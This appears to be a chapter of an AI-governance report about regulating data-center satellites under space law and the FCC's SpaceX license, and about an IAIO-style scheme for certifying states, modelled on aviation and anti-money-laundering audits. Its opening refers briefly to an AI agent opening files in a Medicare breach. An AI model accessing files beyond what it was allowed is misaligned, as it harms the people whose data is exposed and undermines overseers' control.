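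A claim over an incident like the Medicare breach would fail even earlier, because OpenAI's agent opened files without hurting anyone or destroying anything. Victims of an agent running on a satellite would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits against the developer or the satellite's operator, as they would if the server were on land. Australia could also argue that the United States had failed to supervise a national activity under Article VI, but it would have to persuade the United States, or a court whose jurisdiction the United States had accepted, that hacking from a satellite is an activity in space.

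### What SpaceX's license regulates

These questions became less theoretical on November 25, 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million data center satellites called Starmind. The first satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The full plan is very ambitious, since SpaceX had just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit when it received the license. In its stock market filing, SpaceX said it expects deployment to start as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*).

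Other companies are at earlier stages. Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips in October, and China put one called Supercomputing-1 into orbit in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin is waiting for the FCC to decide on its application, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

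SpaceX's first satellite design has 120 kilowatts for computing. If each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of supporting equipment, a satellite could run about 100 chips like Nvidia's H100. At the training speed assumed in earlier chapters, about 300 satellites could reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations within 100 days. Matching the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would take more than 8,000 satellites. Training across hundreds of satellites would also be at least as hard as training across separate data centers on the ground, so orbital data centers will probably be more useful at first for running finished models.

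The license covers orbits, backup radio frequencies, debris and deployment deadlines, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. IBTimes UK adds that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 kilometers but wants a final plan before any go higher. Neither these conditions nor the objections reported in the press concern the models on board. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed the application, and the FCC's decision discusses the risks of collisions, failed disposal and casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

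The FCC would have trouble adding a condition about AI safety. Its power comes from the Communications Act, and some members of Congress think it has already gone too far by regulating collisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee objected to new space safety rules in July. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that the agency may regulate debris as a supplement to its control of radio spectrum, because debris endangers communications satellites. A rule about testing AI models for dangerous abilities has no clear connection to protecting radio communications.

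The satellites will mainly communicate with one another by laser. The Communications Act covers radio, so an operator that used only lasers might not need an FCC license. No American agency has had general authority over what private companies do in orbit, and an August 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing new kinds of activity. The United States has a treaty duty to supervise orbital data centers, but the license it has issued mostly concerns where they fly.

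### What governments hold on the ground

Inspectors cannot board a satellite. They could examine the hardware before launch, but the operator can upload a different model the next day, so later checks would have to rely on records kept on the ground. Shutting down a satellite is easier than inspecting it if the operator cooperates. A court in Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, could order the company to switch off a tenant's servers, which it could do within minutes. If SpaceX refused, officers could go to its control center, but they would need people who knew how to operate it.

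The United States has unusually strong reach over this operator, SpaceX, because it also needs American launch licenses and customers. It would lose far more by leaving than by complying with any likely safety duty. But the developer that rents the servers can move its model from orbit to a data center in Virginia or Malaysia as easily as from one cloud company to another, so an orbital host is no better placed than a ground-based one to make a developer behave safely over the long run.

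Foreign governments have fewer ways to control servers in orbit. They can refuse to license a ground station or prohibit the service on their territory, but the satellites can pass data to one another and send it down in another country. Market rules still constrain a developer that wants paying customers, and the EU's AI Act makes no exception for servers in orbit.

Restricting the chip supply gives the United States less control in orbit than it first appears. American export rules do not treat launching an item into space as an export. An American company that launches chips from Texas therefore seems to be treated much like one that installs them in Virginia, where the November rule on remote access does not apply. If so, a Chinese developer that can no longer rent a large number of American chips in Malaysia could rent them in orbit, unless the Commerce Department changes the rule before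 the satellites are ready.

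## Certifying states instead of developers

Governments that regulate AI through customers, chips or servers have to deal with developers one at a time. They could instead assess how well each state supervises its developers, and refuse models from states that do it badly. Civil aviation has worked partly this way for decades, and in 2023 researchers proposed a similar system for AI.

### How an aircraft gets its nationality

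Under Articles 17 to 21 of the 1944 Chicago Convention (United Nations, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1948), aircraft, much like ships, have the nationality of the state that registers them. An aircraft can have only one valid registration at a time, but its owner can move it to another register. Each state sets its own conditions for registration and must tell other states on request who owns an aircraft. These articles don't require a genuine link, so in theory an airline could choose a register as freely as a shipowner does.

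A lax register is less useful to an airline, however. The state of registration must issue or approve each aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licenses. Under Article 33, other states have to recognize these certificates and licenses only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. A scheduled airline also needs permission from every state it flies to, so if a government certifies planes without inspecting them, other states may refuse to admit its airlines.

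Leasing complicates this, because the state that registers a plane may be far from the airline that flies it. Suppose an Irish company registers a plane in Ireland and rents it to a Kenyan airline. Irish inspectors would have to supervise maintenance in Nairobi. Article 83 *bis*, which took effect in 1997, lets Ireland transfer its duties over the plane's airworthiness, crew licenses, radio and compliance with flight rules to the state where the airline has its principal place of business. Ireland is then no longer responsible for the duties it transferred. Turcot's *Using ICAO's Enhanced Tools for the Implementation of Article 83 bis* reports that 180 states have joined this arrangement and that the plane must carry a summary of the agreement for inspectors to read.

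The transfer is optional, and without an agreement the duties stay with Ireland. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015) says that ICAO has no legal authority to review the contents of these agreements. A state could therefore transfer its duties to a government with hardly any inspectors. Still, Article 83 bis puts supervision where people run the airline, which for an AI developer would be its seat. An AI version would need a treaty that first gave the state of incorporation some duties to transfer.

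### Auditing the inspectors

ICAO has audited governments since 1999. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* lists eight elements of a national aviation authority's work that auditors examine: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, trained technical staff, guidance and tools, licensing, continuing surveillance, and a process for getting safety problems fixed. The law must give inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records. New York's RAISE Act would fail an equivalent test for AI because it doesn't authorize officials to enter a laboratory.

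A state's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

The average for 2022 to 2024 was 68.67%. States did worst at resolving safety problems (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and having qualified staff (63.21%), which suggests that governments find it easier to write aviation rules than to employ people to apply them. Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a world average of 69% for 2025, with the same three weaknesses.

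ICAO can't ground an airline or force an audit on an unwilling state. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit program, counts 20 audits and similar activities in 2025 and seven postponements. ICAO reports that the Philippines was one of the states that asked to postpone. The program identified 2,862 failings that year and closed 985.

In serious cases ICAO declares a "significant safety concern", which means that a state may be unable to oversee its aviation industry properly. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* notes that this doesn't necessarily mean any particular airline or aircraft is deficient, so a government's failings can hurt a careful airline.

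### Ratings that cost airlines their routes

The pressure to meet the standards comes from states with large markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration checks foreign authorities against ICAO's standards and can keep a failing country's airlines out. In practice, airlines from a country that fails can usually keep their existing US routes but can't add new ones.

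The European Union also publishes a list of banned airlines. They may not even fly over EU territory, and the list can include airlines with no flights to Europe, according to Delpero's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?* (2026). In June 2026 the EU had complete bans on 154 airlines, down from 169 a year earlier, Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) reports. Some bans cover every airline a country certifies, while others cover a single company.

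Some evidence suggests that this pressure changes how governments supervise. India lost its top US rating in January 2014, partly because it had too few full-time flight inspectors, and regained it in April 2015 after recruiting more. Kyrgyzstan took much longer. The EU banned all its airlines in 2006. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The EU lifted the ban only in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. The ban gave Kyrgyzstan a reason to improve, but the country probably needed the foreign training as well.

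Rising audit scores are weaker evidence. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after an ICAO visit in April 2026. On such a visit, ICAO checks whether a state has fixed failings that auditors found earlier, so the score is much more likely to rise than to fall. The long-term accident record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and pilot training account for some of that improvement, and audits began only in 1999.

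### The proposal for AI

Trager and colleagues want to apply this approach to civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, or more precisely jurisdictions, and leave the supervision of developers to national governments. The process would have five steps:

1. Countries with AI regulators help others to set up similar agencies, and exchange experts with them.
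2. The IAIO works with those regulators to write minimum standards, starting with threats to public safety.
3. Each state puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
4. The IAIO examines both the law and the state's ability to enforce it, and certifies the state if both are adequate.
5. Certified states refuse products that depend on AI from uncertified states, and may also stop selling them advanced chips.

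The proposal doesn't settle the standards, but it sketches one version with three kinds of license. A developer would need one license to train and release any model above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, and another to operate as a large-scale training company. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not serve unlicensed developers. These thresholds are low, since 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a month at the training speed assumed in earlier chapters. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the compute threshold as training became more efficient.

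Certification would mainly make it more expensive for a developer to move its training to a state with no safety rules. Suppose a developer could save $200 million a year by training in such a state, and earns $10 billion a year from customers in certified states. Today it might keep those customers after the move, as long as it met their countries' rules. Under the proposal, it would lose the $10 billion a year, because certified states would accept only AI trained in certified states. It would gain little by moving its training from one certified state to another, because they would all have similar rules.

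Other participants would also have reasons to join. States with leading developers would keep their access to foreign markets, and poorer states would get better access to the technology. Developers that already face strict rules at home would want their competitors to face them too. Trager and colleagues compare this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer and which American industry is thought to have supported partly for this reason.

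Enforcement is usually a weak point of such agreements, because each government would rather let others bear the cost of cutting off trade. The proposal therefore makes trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that kept buying from uncertified countries would risk its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another, leaving only a weaker, voluntary agreement.

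### Three existing systems

The proposal draws on aviation, shipping and banking. The banking model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations for national laws and practices, and it assesses whether a country achieves 11 practical results. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey" or "black" list. A bank in London may ask for more documents before it accepts a payment from a listed country, or refuse the business. Listing can therefore hurt a country without a formal fine.

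| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines states | ICAO | International Maritime Organization | FATF |
| What the examiners produce | A score and a list of failings | An audit report | An assessment, and a public list of weak states |
| Who applies the pressure | Aviation authorities that refuse flights | Port states that inspect and detain ships | Banks and foreign governments |

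None of the three bodies certifies a state as fit to trade. Other countries normally do business with a state until they find something wrong with it, whereas under the IAIO they would exclude a state until it was certified. That would put more pressure on governments to join, but it would also do more damage if the IAIO were slow, because a competent regulator could wait years for an audit while its developers lost their customers.

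According to Trager and colleagues, World Trade Organization rules would probably permit the trade restrictions because states may restrict trade to protect life or essential security. The rules do forbid arbitrary discrimination, so a state with a good regulator but no certificate could reasonably complain.

### A state with a law but no examiners

A hypothetical country, Velda, wants to attract data centers. It copies the IAIO's model law word for word and opens an AI authority with 15 lawyers and nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. A San Francisco developer applies to train there and submits test results that seem to show its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The lawyers check that every section of the form is complete and grant the license. A specialist might have noticed that the developer tested the model without the search tools that users would have.

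If the IAIO scored states as ICAO does, Velda could score fairly well. Suppose there are 200 questions, of which 80 concern laws, regulations and the existence of an authority. Velda passes all 80. It also passes half of the other 120 by showing the auditors written procedures that nobody has ever used. It scores 140 out of 200, or 70%, slightly above the world average in aviation.

The IAIO could avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for each element, so that good laws could not make up for missing staff. It could also give the authority a model with a known dangerous ability and check whether the authority's examiners find that ability. ICAO has recently trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish procedures that exist only on paper from those that officials use. IAIO auditors would need the same skill, plus enough technical knowledge to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

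Velda would struggle to hire people with that knowledge, because most of them work for a small number of companies that can pay far more than a government. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could examine developers on behalf of states like Velda, though the states would still have to impose any penalties. Velda would then no longer need its own experts to check developers, but if it depended on the developer for taxes and jobs, it might ignore a bad report, so the IAIO would have to be willing to withdraw Velda's certificate.

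Velda could also share examiners with its neighbors. Several groups of countries already pool aviation inspectors in regional bodies, and ICAO assesses whether these bodies are competent. Alternatively, Velda could transfer its duties to the United States under an agreement like those made under Article 83 *bis*, since the developer's seat is in San Francisco. That would make sense only if the United States had the necessary law and examiners.

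### Great powers and their secrets

The United States would probably fail at the first step because it has no general federal safety law. It might argue that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are enough, but none of them requires a license to train a model. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up most of the world's leading models or make an exception for it. They would probably make the exception. Members can put pressure on a small country like Velda by restricting access to their markets, but they have much less power over a country whose products they all need.

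Governments also worry that inspectors would steal technical secrets. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would inspect the developers, while the IAIO would examine only the regulators. The organization could also restrict sensitive information to a few staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with material from national intelligence services. That agency reserves board seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and a similar rule for AI might persuade powerful states that they could protect their interests.

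These precautions would help, but some standards depend on the secrets themselves. Suppose an American developer finds a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. A model that once took 10^24 operations would then take 10^23 and fall below the licensing threshold. The IAIO would have to know about the method before it could lower the threshold, but the United States might not want China to learn of it. Trager and colleagues accept that states will sometimes withhold such information.

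They also suggest starting with a small group of friendly countries, which would share more and could agree faster. Such a group seems more realistic than a worldwide body, but rivals would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate.

### Products that show no trace of the model

A customs officer can turn away a plane but has no reliable way to tell which model helped make a product. A German toy company might buy software from a supplier in Poland whose programmers used a model trained in an uncertified state, and nothing in the toy would reveal this. The timber industry addresses a similar problem by certifying every company that handles the wood between the forest and the shop. Doing the same for AI would require records for almost everything businesses make.

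The rule would be much easier to enforce if it covered only models and the services that give access to them. A cloud company in a certified state could be required to show where each model it offers was trained, and licensed data centers would have records to support the claim. Trager and colleagues also rely on export controls, since chips are physical goods that only one owner can hold at a time. Neither measure would do much about published weights, so the system would have to regulate those models before release, while the developer still needed a licensed data center.

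### Standards that governments do not yet share

ICAO's auditors can compare a country's rules with detailed international standards, but AI regulators have less to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it studied dealt with the same four functions in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 do so by description or by the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. An IAIO auditor might therefore find that two countries' laws on "general-purpose AI" cover different models.

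The agreement on subjects may still be enough to start narrowly. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of computing providers, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and reducing bias. The IAIO could begin by requiring states to receive and investigate incident reports, which needs no agreement on how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Its certificate would then be little evidence of whether a state's developers were safe, and members would find it hard to justify a trade ban against states that lacked one.

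### Reforms that exist on paper

Governments under pressure may make the changes that are easiest to show an auditor. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's finding that 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase mostly concerns laws and institutions, and nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the FATF's effect is hard to assess.

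The FATF tries to deal with this by assessing 11 practical results, and the IAIO could assess results too. It would have less evidence than an aviation auditor, who can look at maintenance logs and decades of accident reports. A state might have no serious AI incidents on record because it supervises well, because its developers were lucky, or because nobody reported them. For some years the best evidence would probably be the regulator's own decisions, such as whether it had ever refused a license or made a developer repeat a test.

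### Steps toward recognizing one another's tests

Governments have taken some steps toward international oversight, but the best-known new bodies don't inspect or certify states. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The next month, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular meeting of governments on AI. These may help countries agree on the risks, and the IAIO would need that agreement before it could write standards.

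Mutual recognition of evaluations would be a smaller step than certification. If Japan accepted a British evaluation of a model, the developer would not have to repeat it there. The electrical industry has an international system in which testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not demand duplicate tests. In July 2025, several government AI institutes published the results of a joint exercise in testing AI agents, but they were comparing methods, and none had to accept another's evaluation of a model.

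The EU's AI Act already allows some recognition. Under Article 39, examiners from a country that has an agreement with the EU can assess high-risk systems, but this does not cover general-purpose models.

Recognition would also have to account for frequent changes to models. An airworthiness certificate belongs to a particular aircraft, and mechanics record its repairs, but a developer can change a model without changing its name. A British evaluation would be useful to Japan only if it identified the exact version and safeguards tested, and the developer had to tell both governments when it changed either.
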